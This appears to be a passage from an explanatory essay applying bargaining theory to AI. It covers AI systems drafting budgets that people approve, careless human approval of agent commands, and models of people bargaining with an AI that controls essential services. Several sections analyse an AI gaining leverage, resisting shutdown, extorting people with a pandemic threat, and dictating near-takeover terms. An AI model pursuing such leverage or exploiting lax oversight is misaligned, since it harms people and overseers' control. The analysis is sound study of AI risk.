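| The threatening state spent more on its military than the target | 36.2% (59 of 163) | 59.6% (28 of 47) |
| Only the threatening state had nuclear weapons | 18.2% (6 of 33) | 45.8% (81 of 177) |
| The threatening state made a show of force | 50.0% (81 of 162) | 12.5% (6 of 48) |
| The threatening state was a democracy | 40.0% (26 of 65) | 42.1% (61 of 145) |

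Being able to do more harm evidently did not guarantee success. Sechser suggests that a target facing a powerful opponent has more reason to protect its reputation for standing firm, because giving in once may invite further demands. This explanation fits the assurance problem well.

But the comparisons do not show that military strength makes threats fail, because each looks at a single characteristic without adjusting for the others. A weak state that expects to lose may give in to a strong one before the strong one makes an explicit threat. The data would omit these easy successes, just as a record of vetoes omits the bills that Congress changed to avoid a veto. A weak state may also threaten a stronger one only when it has an unusually good chance of success.

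The difference between threats with and without a show of force is the largest of the four. Moving troops may have convinced targets that the threat was serious. But states probably moved troops more often when they cared more about the dispute, so their determination could explain the result instead. Either way, these displays do not seem to have frightened most targets into resisting, which they might have done if the assurance dilemma were always severe.

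Success rates also depend on what researchers count. Pauly cites studies in which American threats worked 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, and an average of 35 percent across major studies of coercion. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, find that attempts at nuclear compellence succeeded 30 percent of the time. Sechser's figure of 18.2 percent covers all military threats by nuclear states against states without nuclear weapons. He thinks only one of the six successes, a Soviet threat against France in 1956, could plausibly have involved the use of a nuclear weapon. *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* warns that some widely used datasets contain few threats of any kind and don't properly measure whether threats worked.

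These success rates don't show whether weak threats or weak assurances caused the failures, so Pauly examines negotiations over nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. One of his best cases is Libya, which agreed to give up its programme in 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq. In Pauly's account, fear was not enough to secure the agreement, because the invasion also made Muammar Gaddafi more afraid that the United States and Britain would disarm him and then attack. They spent months reassuring him, partly by showing him how much they already knew, but in 2011 their air forces helped to overthrow him.

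Iran's behaviour in 2003 fits the theory less well. Iran cut back its work on nuclear weapons under the threat of an American attack, although nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly replies that Iran made only a partial concession, moved some of the work to less visible programmes, and then looked for assurances. Apparently, a severe enough threat can produce concessions even when the target doubts that conceding will protect it.

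*The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a thesis based on more than 124,000 archival documents, covers threats and military mobilisations by American presidents since 1970. Its results cast doubt on theories about assurances, reputation and costly signals. Pauly's four cases are good evidence that fear of further punishment can prevent an agreement, but they cannot establish how often it does.

### What the threatened side can do

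B may be able to threaten A in return. Suppose B can bring a lawsuit that would cost A 50 and B 10. Each company now decides whether to threaten the other, and Nash's solution divides the 100 as follows:

| | B does not threaten | B threatens a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| A does not threaten | A 50, B 50 | A 30, B 70 |
| A threatens a price war | A 70, B 30 | A 50, B 50 |

Each company does better by making its threat, whatever the other does. When both do, they split equally, just as they would have without threats, but each would now lose 70 if the talks broke down.

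If A can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, B cannot use the lawsuit to bargain for a better one. The threat of a lawsuit may still discourage A from starting the price war, since A would lose 70 instead of 20 if B sued. But suing would cost B 10, so A may doubt this threat just as B doubts the threat of a price war.

B could instead strike first by trying to destroy A's ability to harm it. Suppose A demands 55 and threatens B with a loss of 60 if it refuses. The attempt costs B 30 and works two times out of three. If it fails, A inflicts the full loss. Striking first therefore costs B 50 on average (30 plus a third of 60), which is less than the 55 A demands. If A knows this, it should demand less than 50 or make B's attempt less likely to succeed.

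A first strike looks even more attractive to B if it expects to suffer whatever it does. In 1941, the United States restricted Japan's oil supplies to pressure its government, and Japan went to war instead of giving in. As Mohseni notes, a party that expects its opponent to grow stronger may also prefer to act while it still can, because the opponent cannot credibly promise to keep to today's terms. If A suspects that B is about to strike, A has a reason to strike first. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

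B is usually safer repairing the fallback before a dispute starts. If B builds up other sources of income so that a price war would cost it only 20, the war would no longer hurt B more than A, and Nash's solution returns to an equal split. B's share rises from 30 to 50, so the repair is worth up to 20 to B. If A can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the repair is worth up to 40, because the most A can demand falls from 160 to 120.

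If B is a company that depends on A's parts, it could keep a stock of them or pay a second supplier. Waiting until a dispute begins is risky, because a new supplier needs time to start production and A can set an earlier deadline. A might also make its demand sooner if it sees B becoming less dependent. B therefore has reason to keep its preparations secret until they are finished, and then to make sure A knows about them.

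## What power does an AI gain by drafting the options that people approve?

AI systems now write code, plans, budgets and shortlists that a person accepts or refuses. In the setter model, the AI system is the proposer and the person is the veto holder. If the person refuses, the fallback is to do the work unaided or leave it undone.

In *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) model a similar arrangement, in which the AI system only sends messages and the user keeps the power to take or veto any action that has consequences. They attribute preferences to the system because training and its designers' choices lead it to act as though it preferred some outputs to others. In this sense, an AI system can have an ideal point too.

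*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) applies the idea to groups. In its simplest model, a person votes for an AI-written compromise if it is closer to their ideal point than the status quo is, like the voter in the school budget example.

### How the limit rises without a threat

Suppose the manager of a small company asks an AI system to draft the yearly budget for computers and software. She wants 40, but the system favours 100, perhaps because its training rewarded ambitious plans. If she rejects the draft, she will write the budget herself, overlook some of the company's needs and arrive at 30. She therefore accepts any draft up to 50.

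After two years of approving drafts, she is out of practice, and the bookkeeper who knew the company's contracts has left. A budget she wrote herself would now come to 10, so she accepts anything up to 70, which is 20 more than the system could get before. The company let the skill go because the drafts were good enough to make it seem unnecessary, so the system gained this advantage without threatening her.

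Her veto protects her only against drafts that are worse than what she could produce on her own. Before she used the system, the budget was 30, which is 10 below her ideal of 40. Now it is 70, which is 30 above. Each year she was right to approve the draft, given what she could have done without the system, but the budget would be closer to her ideal if she had never used it.

The system also saves her time, which further widens the range of budgets she will accept and, in the setter model, leads to a larger budget. If she dislikes writing the budget herself as much as she dislikes moving 5 units away from her preferred budget, she accepts up to 55 while her skills are intact and up to 75 afterwards.

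None of this happens unless the system's aims differ from the user's:

| Budget she would write herself | System favours 40 | System favours 55 | System favours 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 25 | 40 | 55 | 55 |
| 20 | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| 10 | 40 | 55 | 70 |

A system that favours a budget of 40 will propose 40 whatever the fallback, so the manager loses nothing by depending on it, and the company has little reason to keep its bookkeeper. If an update later changes the system's preferred budget to 100, the approved budget rises from 40 to 70. It would have risen only to 50 if the company had kept the bookkeeper.

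An AI's aims can differ from its user's without any ill intent. Immorlica and colleagues point out that developers often judge a system by how helpful its answers seem during the conversation rather than by how the user's decision turns out. This can reward a system for being convincing or suggesting something new. The researchers construct a case in which a rational user gains nothing from a system that gives only accurate information.

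In another of their examples, the user knows what she wants but not which options are feasible. The system has that information, but its designers have added penalties that steer it away from some options. The user may recognise a good option, but she can't search for it herself. If she understands the penalties and the options perfectly, she can correct for the penalties by misstating her wishes. For example, if the system always adds 15 to the budget she requests, she can ask for 25 to get 40. If she is unsure which options exist, misstating her wishes may leave her with a worse one.

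### The RAND model of human agency

Groups also use AI to make decisions together. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) examines how much say people keep when they do. The paper, which the research organisation RAND published in April 2026, models this using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

The model describes a decision by its decisive coalitions, the groups that can settle it if all their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive without any one of its members. Moon and Boudreaux propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are people or AI systems. They identify three ways in which people can lose influence:

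- **Human disenfranchisement:** fewer people have a role in the decision.
- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems gain decision-making power and become members of decisive groups.
- **AI agenda control:** AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

A committee that decides by majority can illustrate all three. Its human members are A, B and C, and the AI systems are X and Y.

| Arrangement | Minimal decisive coalitions | Coalitions without an AI |
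|---|---|---|
| A, B and C vote | AB, AC, BC | 3 of 3 |
| C loses the seat, so A and B must agree | AB | 1 of 1 |
| X takes C's seat | AB, AX, BX | 1 of 3 |
| X and Y take two seats | AX, AY, XY | 0 of 3 |
| A, B and C vote, but only on what X drafts | ABX, ACX, BCX | 0 of 3 |

X appears in the last row only because the table counts the right to propose as well as the right to vote. If it counted only votes, the result would be the same as when A, B and C decide alone, and the table would not show agenda control. Coleman's power to initiate misses agenda control in the same way.

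Every decisive coalition in the last two arrangements includes an AI, but people have different powers in each. X and Y can outvote A when they have two seats, whereas nothing passes without the votes of two people when X only writes the drafts.

Even a count of coalitions that includes the proposer leaves out the fallback, which here is the budget the manager would write without her AI system. The manager and the system form the same coalition whether that budget is 30 or 10, but the system gets a budget of 50 in the first case and 70 in the second. The count shows whose agreement a decision needs, but not how much they would lose by withholding it.

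Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That description would fit a human dictator or a committee of people who must all agree, so the coalition's membership matters too. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says he fears an outcome in which AI systems are in control. They might not give power back, people might lack the skills to take it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

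To avoid this, Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing how AI systems affect human decision-making, as well as their capabilities and safety. They suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to track who belongs to decisive coalitions over time and to check whether people could take decisions back. This last check comes closest to measuring the fallback, because taking decisions back depends on whether the organisation still has the necessary expertise.

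The model assumes that we can identify who can settle a decision, and that we can describe an AI system as a member of that group. This is easier for a committee with written voting rules than for an office where people informally follow a system's advice. The model also doesn't establish how much influence people have already lost in any real institution. In June 2026, according to Boudreaux, RAND was still developing "agency audits" to assess this.

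### Do people read what they approve?

Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations. Programmers rarely override Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, when it asks for permission to run a command. They approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful reader would also approve. Even the careful voter in the basic setter model approves every offer. To detect careless approval, researchers need to include a proposal that a careful person would refuse.

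In an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, replaced the text of one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

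Running the command would be worse than not running it, so the testers are unlikely to have approved it because they thought it through and preferred it. But they were using a test environment instead of their own code, so they had less to lose. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not what the study measured. Anthropic was also using the results to support replacing manual review with its own automated check.

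The same users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 percent of them. They may look at a plan more carefully because it covers a whole task, whereas permission requests interrupt them dozens of times a day. Rejecting a plan may also cause little delay if the agent can quickly write another.

The remaining 61 percent of plans may not have been what users wanted most. A user who wants 40 and would manage only 10 alone has good reason to approve a plan of 70. Researchers could test this by also showing some users a rival plan of 40. If users approve 70 when it is the only plan but choose 40 when they see both, they were reading carefully and settling for the best plan available.

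A proposer can gain far more from careless approval than from a bad fallback. Suppose the manager would write a budget of 30 herself, so she would refuse anything above 50 if she read the draft properly. If she catches an excessive draft 13.6 percent of the time, a system that drafts 100 gets about 90 on average. Drafting 50 would get the system more only if she caught at least 71 percent of such drafts. This ignores that she might stop using a system after catching it once, which would make excessive drafts riskier.

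Anthropic's alternative to manual review, called auto mode, uses a second AI system to check each action. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that people had approved. People refused only six that it would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. In Tsebelis's terms, the automated check had almost absorbed the human veto, which added very little.

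Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment because people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

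Anthropic began making auto mode the default for several subscription plans in August. In Moon and Boudreaux's terms, this resembles AI enfranchisement, because an AI system now makes decisions that people used to make. Auto mode may well handle dangerous commands better, since most testers did not use their veto when they needed it. However, its check mainly looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It might stop an agent from deleting a database, but it wouldn't help a manager who approves 70 because she doesn't know that 40 is possible.

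### Can people still work without AI?

Even a careful reviewer depends on the fallback, and people seem to find working without AI less and less acceptable. METR (2026), a research organisation that studies AI capabilities, tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. This became difficult because significantly more developers declined to take part, saying they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers also said they had held some tasks back from the experiment for this reason.

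Lower pay may also have discouraged some developers, since METR had cut it from $150 to $50 an hour. The refusals do not show that developers had lost skill, because someone can be as capable as ever and still dislike doing by hand what an AI system does in minutes.

In the setter model, if drafts improve while the manager's own work stays the same, her fallback is still 30 and she still refuses anything above 50. Her limit rises only if refusing leaves her with a worse result than before. Lost skill can cause this, but so can a deadline that assumes everyone uses AI. A developer who could write a program in two weeks has no useful fallback if the customer expects it on Friday.

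People can also lose knowledge that they depend on one another to maintain. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models decisions that require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of a person's own situation. When people work to learn something, they also add to the shared knowledge. AI agents reduce the incentive to do this work, so the shared knowledge can shrink.

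So practice alone may not preserve the manager's fallback. She might also need up-to-date training and colleagues who can answer her questions. If other companies stop maintaining this knowledge, her own budget may get worse even though she has done nothing differently.

According to the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can make people better off in this model, but very accurate AI can do more harm by eroding shared knowledge than it does good by giving better advice. Shared knowledge can also reach a tipping point at which it falls too low. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it explains in theory how a fallback could deteriorate but does not measure whether that is happening.

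### Other options, edits and second opinions

Users of AI systems rarely face a strict take-it-or-leave-it offer. The manager can ask for another draft. If she tells the system to write a budget of 40 and it does, she has in effect made the proposal herself. This works if she knows 40 is feasible and can check the result.

If the person approving a budget only asks the AI for "more options", she still has no competing proposer, because the same system chooses all of them. Suppose the system's target is 100 and it has correctly predicted that she will accept at most 70. It could offer her budgets of 70, 75 and 80, and she would choose 70.

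The approver can also edit the draft, which protects her as well as a right to amend would if editing is easy. Suppose she wants a budget of 40, and she dislikes the effort of changing a draft to 40 as much as a budget 15 units away from it. She then accepts nothing above 55, even if rejecting the draft would leave her with 10. But editing a budget requires much of the same knowledge as writing one. If she gets so out of practice that the effort feels like 30 units, she accepts drafts up to 70, as she would if she couldn't edit.

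A second AI system can compete with the first if their aims differ in a useful way. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies a user who consults several AI systems, none of which fully shares her aims. It finds that competing systems can serve her about as well as a perfectly aligned one if a weighted average of their preferences is close to her own.

For example, suppose that a manager wants 40 and that dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from an ideal point. If one system favours 10 and another favours 100, giving the first twice as much weight as the second produces preferences that peak at 40, so the manager's preferences meet the condition. If the systems favour 70 and 100, every weighted average peaks between those numbers, so none can represent the manager's preferences.

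*Emergent Alignment via Competition* also finds that the user can do nearly as well by trying all the systems and then choosing one. Adding systems helps if it makes their aims more diverse. Several systems trained to seem helpful in the same way might all recommend budgets that are too large, and consulting more of them would only make the manager more confident in a bad draft.

Someone also has to compare the proposals, and if the manager leaves this to an AI assistant, it may choose too quickly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market where AI agents acted for customers who wanted a restaurant meal or a building contractor. Other agents represented the businesses and sent them proposals.

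The customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market. They rarely chose the third. In the contractor market, for example, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent. Position in the search results mattered much less to most of the leading models, so the advantage came mainly from answering first.

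Taking the first of several equally good offers does no harm, but the agents also did worse when they had more options. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit minus what they paid fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Bansal and colleagues suggest that irrelevant businesses may have confused some agents and made a poor offer more likely to arrive first.

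The customers and businesses were invented, GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and newer models may compare offers better. Still, if an assistant accepts the first adequate draft, competition from a second system that writes a better one a minute later does not constrain the first. The manager can reduce this problem by telling the assistant to collect every draft before choosing, or by comparing the drafts herself.

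Boudreaux told RAND that he writes down his own ideas before he consults an AI model because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. The manager could do the same by sketching a budget before she asks for a draft. Even a rough sketch would give her an alternative to the system's proposal, and writing one each year would help her stay able to budget without the system.

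## Could an AI that controls the fallback dictate terms?

A manager who approves AI drafts can lose power by getting out of practice. An AI system would have more direct power if it could also decide what happens when people reject its drafts.

Suppose an AI system runs a city's electricity grid and proposes the city's yearly budget for computing, on a scale from 0 to 100. The residents want 40, the system favours 100, and last year's budget was 35. If last year's budget continues after a refusal, the residents will accept nothing above 45. If the system can also respond to a refusal by cutting off the power, they may accept much more.

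The argument that an AI could dictate terms applies this reasoning to all essential services, such as water, payments and medical care. An AI that runs them could offer to keep running them on its own terms. People could refuse, but the consequences might be so bad that they never would.

### What the threat needs in order to work

The argument depends on five conditions:

- The loss of the service is severe, and people can't soon repair it.
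- No other supplier can take over.
- People believe that the AI would withhold the service.
- The AI loses less from withholding it than people do.
- People expect that complying will end the matter.

Suppose a lasting blackout would hurt the residents as much as moving the budget another 50 units away from 40. Refusing would then cost them 55 units in total, because last year's budget is already 5 units from what they want. How much they accept depends on what they expect to happen:

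| What the residents expect | Highest budget they accept |
|---|---|
| No blackout, whatever they do | 45 |
| A lasting blackout if they refuse, and none if they accept | 95 |
| The same, but engineers can limit the harm to a fifth | 55 |
| The same, but another supplier can take over at once | 45 |
| A one in two chance of a lasting blackout if they refuse, and none if they accept | 70 |
| A certain blackout if they refuse, and a one in two chance of one even if they accept | 70 |

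As in the price war between two companies, the AI's own loss from the fallback affects the terms mainly when the two sides can exchange offers. That loss can also make the AI's threat harder to believe, for example if it threatens a blackout that would also stop its own servers.

The AI has an especially hard time convincing people that complying will end the matter, because it still runs the grid after the residents approve 95 and could make another demand next month.

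The same argument applies if a company controls the AI and sets the conditions itself. The residents would be just as dependent, but a court can order the people at the company to restore the power.

### Mohseni's bargain between people and AI

Mohseni asks whether people could remain as well off as they were before AI, even if the AI did not care about them. The model treats all people as one party and all AI systems as another, and the two bargain over a fixed stock of resources. People get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. The result depends on the following quantities:

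- **θ** is the AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps without people's help. At 0 it can produce nothing alone, and at 1 it doesn't need people at all.
- ***x̄*** is the share people need to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. With less than this, they can't help the AI.
- ***x*ₕ** is the share that makes people as well off as they were before AI.
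- **δ** is the part of their former payoff that people lose if bargaining fails.
- **γ** is the AI's loss if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce.
- ***p*** is the AI's bargaining power. As *p* approaches 1, the AI gets the best deal for itself that people will accept, as if it could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

For the calculations, Mohseni gives people a payoff of 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* measures how productive resources are in their hands. Each extra unit helps them less than the one before. Before AI, people have all the resources (*x* = 1) and *s* is 1, so their payoff is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632.

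Suppose AI raises *s* to 4. People then need only a quarter of the resources to get 0.632 again, because 4 × 0.25 is 1. Let *x̄* be 0.05 and δ be one half, so people would lose half their former payoff if bargaining failed. For now, γ is 0, so the AI loses nothing except people's help.

An AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only if their help is worth more to it than what it gives up. Suppose it could produce 100 with all the resources and people's full help, or 75 if it left them a quarter of the resources in return for that help. Without their help, it produces a fraction θ of the 100. If θ is 0.6, it produces 60 alone, so it would rather leave people a quarter. If θ is 0.8, it produces 80 alone and won't give them that much.

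A bargain that leaves both sides better off than they would be alone therefore exists only if θ is below 0.75. In general, θ must be less than 1 minus the larger of *x*ₕ and *x̄*, which is the first part of Proposition 1. The AI's capability doesn't affect this limit. If θ is 0.6, an AI ten times as capable produces 750 with people's help and 600 alone, so it makes the same choice.

The two sides may fail to reach such a bargain even if one exists. By Proposition 2, as *p* approaches 1, people end up with either their fallback or the payoff from *x̄*, whichever is larger. Their fallback is half of 0.632, or 0.316, and a share of 0.05 is worth only 0.181 to them, so they get about 0.316. The AI can give them that payoff by leaving them only about 9.5 percent of the resources.

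We can also work out what people would get if both sides had equal bargaining power:

| AI's independence (θ) | Could a bargain restore people's former payoff of 0.632? | People's payoff with equal bargaining power | People's payoff if the AI has nearly all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | yes | 0.755 | 0.316 |
| 0.6 | yes | 0.596 | 0.316 |
| 0.8 | no | 0.440 | 0.316 |
| 0.9 | no | 0.323 | 0.316 |

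When θ is 0.6, people end up slightly worse off than before AI, even with equal bargaining power. The AI's dependence on them helps, but their fallback if bargaining fails is bad.

Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of the model's parameters. In 62.3 percent of them, a bargain could benefit both sides without any care on the AI's part, but the two sides reached one in only 36.8 percent. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges and are not probabilities.

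### Why the fallback differs from life before AI

People compare the AI's offer with what would happen if they refused it now. They can't choose to go back to life before AI. In the example, an offer worth 0.4 is better than the fallback of 0.316, so they should accept it, even though they used to have 0.632.

This gap can open if people forget how to run their own services, as in the city with the grid, or if a conflict destroys some of what they had. It can also open if the AI competes with them for land, energy and materials, leaving them less to live on if the two sides separate.

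If people's fallback is a quarter below their former payoff, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power has to leave them 0.474. If it is three quarters below, their fallback is only 0.158, but they get 0.181 because the AI still gives them the 5 percent of resources that keeps them working. This minimum resembles what an owner spends to maintain a machine, and it disappears once the AI no longer needs them.

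People may still have some leverage if they can harm the AI. The second part of Proposition 1 adds this harm, γ, to the AI's dependence on people, 1 − θ. For people to keep a quarter of the resources, the sum must be greater than 0.25. If θ is 0.9, the AI's dependence on people is only 0.1, which isn't enough. If people can also destroy a fifth of what the AI could produce, the sum rises to 0.3, which is enough.

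If θ is 1, people are protected only if they can destroy more than a quarter of what the AI can produce. Damage worth 30 meets that threshold when the AI can produce 100, but if its capacity grows to 1,000, the same damage is only 3 percent and no longer protects them. The AI would also be better off without people in this case, so it would have a reason to remove their ability to harm it.

Once people have neither kind of leverage, they depend on how much the AI cares about them. Mohseni calls this alignment and measures it from 0, where only the AI's own output counts, to 1, where only people's payoff counts. In our example, a fully independent AI with nearly all the bargaining power needs an alignment of about 0.40 if its capability is 1, 0.87 if it is 10, and 0.99 if it is 100. The exact numbers depend on the units of measurement. The required alignment rises with capability because a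 more capable AI gives up more output for each unit of resources it leaves to people.

This last result assumes that the AI can always use more resources to pursue its goals. An AI with a limited goal might leave people plenty while giving up little. The model also assumes that AI systems will become more independent as they become more capable, but an AI may continue to need people if new tasks for them keep appearing.

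The model also takes as given the harm people would suffer if bargaining failed, so it doesn't address whether an AI would actually withhold a service or whether people would believe it would.

### Which people have the leverage

The AI may depend on people in general without depending on anyone in particular. Suppose it can't work without electricity, but any of three identical power companies can supply it. Each company gets a payoff of 0.316 without a deal. If one asks for 0.5, another can win the contract by asking for 0.4, and they undercut each other until the price falls to 0.316. This is Proposition 8, and it holds however badly the AI needs electricity.

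The companies could get more by bargaining together, or if one of them controlled something the AI could not buy elsewhere. Mohseni gives an example in which 5 percent of the population controls the computing that the AI depends on. This group stays better off than before AI, even if the AI has no alignment, until θ passes 0.92. At a θ of 0.5, everyone else already needs the AI to have an alignment of 0.81. The gap is large because the example assumes that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict.

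Control over chips or data centres therefore doesn't automatically protect everybody, because the people who hold it might use it to get a good deal for themselves.

Competition can also work in people's favour. If several AI systems want to work with people and only one can, they bid against each other until people get a share of 1 − θ. When θ is 0.6, people get 40 percent of the resources and a payoff of 0.798, well above the earlier 0.632. When θ is 0.9, they get 10 percent and a payoff of only 0.330. Competition gives people the full value of their help, but that value falls as AI systems become more independent. Competition may also fail if the rivals are copies of one model, because they might bargain as a single party.

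### Can trade and legal rights protect people?

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that trade could give people and AI systems a reason to avoid conflict. Under present law, people control an AI system's fallback because the system is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner can switch it off or retrain it, and the state will enforce that decision.

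Salib and Goldstein expect a sufficiently capable AI to resist. In their model, people and the AI each decide whether to attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

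Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Giving the AI a right not to be switched off might not solve the problem. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the AI gets 1,000 from fighting people who exploit it. The right raises its payoff from obeying them to 1,500, so it prefers to obey. But if people became kinder and left it alone, it would do better by attacking them. People also can't credibly promise to respect the right as AI systems become more capable.

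Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then sell people a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals. A court can enforce a deal of this size, but nobody could enforce a promise not to destroy the other side. Over many such deals, both sides may gain more from trade than from an attack. War would still be an equilibrium, because each side would want to strike if it expected the other to do so. But legal rights could help both sides expect peace.

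People might have something to sell even if AI systems surpassed them at every task. Suppose an AI can spend an hour either on research worth 1,000 or on maintaining its servers. If people can do the maintenance for 50, the AI should pay them, even if it could do the job faster itself. Economists call this comparative advantage. It stops protecting people if the AI has time and computing power to spare, or if feeding people uses energy worth more to the AI than their work.

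Trade can prevent war without giving people good terms. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that destroys 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40 percent. An AI that could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer would give people slightly more than 40 percent and keep nearly 60 percent.

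Contracts could help people most if signed before people depend on the AI. A city could buy a guaranteed supply of electricity for twenty years while it still had other sources. If it waited until only the AI could run the grid, the contract would merely record the AI's demands. Mohseni points out that legal rights support trade only while the AI gains more from trading than from breaking the rules.

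Rights would also let AI systems build up wealth, which they might use to become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein suggest making the rights conditional on AI systems not using that wealth to become better able to harm people. Some experts worry that AI rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law could allow both AI rights and shutdowns, and that a shutdown protocol would be at least as safe and feasible with AI rights as without them.

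### Why an independent AI might leave people alone

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, supports similar rights and is more optimistic about what happens when AI systems no longer need people. In the discussion below the essay, he argues that harming people would become easier for such systems but also less useful, because people would have little power to obstruct them. He compares people in that situation to hunter-gatherers today, who rarely get in the way of anyone else's plans.

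In the model, this means δ is 0. If people lose nothing when bargaining fails, they keep their former payoff of 0.632, even if θ is 1. Mohseni accepts this but adds that an AI could hurt people without meaning to. If it outbids them for land and energy, they are worse off than before, even though it has not attacked or threatened anyone. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that wants little of what people need.

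In a comment on Barnett's essay, Steven Byrnes raised the possibility of extortion. Suppose an AI would profit from a pandemic because it doesn't get sick. It could offer not to release one in exchange for a large payment, and people would rather pay. But the AI could repeat the demand "five minutes later, with orders-of-magnitude higher ransom". As Byrnes observed, bargaining theory counts the payment as better for both sides than a pandemic, but the people who pay are still worse off than if there had been no threat.

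Barnett answered that people would probably still be better off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth. He expected that they could at least retire comfortably, but acknowledged that he had not fully defended this view.

Judging by the model, he would be right if AI raised productivity enough. Suppose AI makes resources 20 times as productive in people's hands instead of 4 times. The 5 percent that keeps them working is then worth 0.632 to them, as much as everything they had before. If AI raises productivity further, they are better off than before even when it has nearly all the bargaining power. But this depends on the AI still needing their work. If it becomes fully independent, it has no reason to give them even 5 percent, however little it would take to satisfy them.

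### Losing leverage without an ultimatum

People could also lose their leverage without being threatened. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people both because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's labour and thought. A government that relies on taxes from workers has a reason to keep those workers productive, but it may care less about them if most of its revenue comes from AI companies.

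Wages connect the two kinds of influence. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 percent of US economic output goes to labour and about 70 percent of output is consumer spending. If AI replaces workers, they lose their income and much of the influence it gives them over what companies produce. Strikes also lose their force if employers can use AI instead.

Competition makes this hard to stop. A company that insists on human oversight may lose customers to one that lets AI make faster decisions. Workers have less reason to learn a skill they expect AI to take over, and companies have less reason to train them, so the fallback can get worse before AI has taken over the work.

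This could happen in the city with the grid if nobody replaced the operators who retired and the local college closed its course for new ones. Like the manager whose bookkeeper left, the residents would then accept a larger budget even though nobody had threatened them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. People might remain rich but have little say over the economy. In the worse case, AI systems would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many could no longer afford basic necessities.

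Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with the argument and emphasises that it doesn't require AI systems to disobey their instructions, revolt or work together against people. He doubts that laws requiring human oversight would help much, because overseers who can't understand a decision and know they are slowing things down have little reason to argue with the AI.

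The argument is a forecast. It starts from the labour share, which had stayed close to 60 percent for over a century. Earlier machines replaced some kinds of work while people moved into others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could also do the work that people would move into. If they are right, a government that watches only for threats from AI could miss most of the loss of power.

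### Would an AI that could win need to bargain?

An AI that could take everything without losing anything would have no reason to offer people a deal. Salib and Goldstein make this exception to their own proposal. They divide AI systems into those that people can reliably control, those that could reliably overpower humanity, and a wide range in between. An AI that could overpower humanity doesn't need people's consent, while one that people can control may not get the chance to make demands, because they can switch it off.

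The threat to withhold a service therefore matters most in the range between these extremes. Even an AI that would probably win a conflict may prefer to bargain if fighting would destroy things it wants. Suppose a war still destroys 20 percent of all resources, but the AI's chance of winning rises:

| AI's chance of winning | What people can expect from fighting | The most that the AI can demand |
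|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 60 |
| 75% | 20 | 80 |
| 95% | 4 | 96 |

The two sides could still avoid a war in each case, but the terms get closer and closer to those of a defeat. Byrnes imagines an extreme final deal in which people agree not to resist in return for a painless death.

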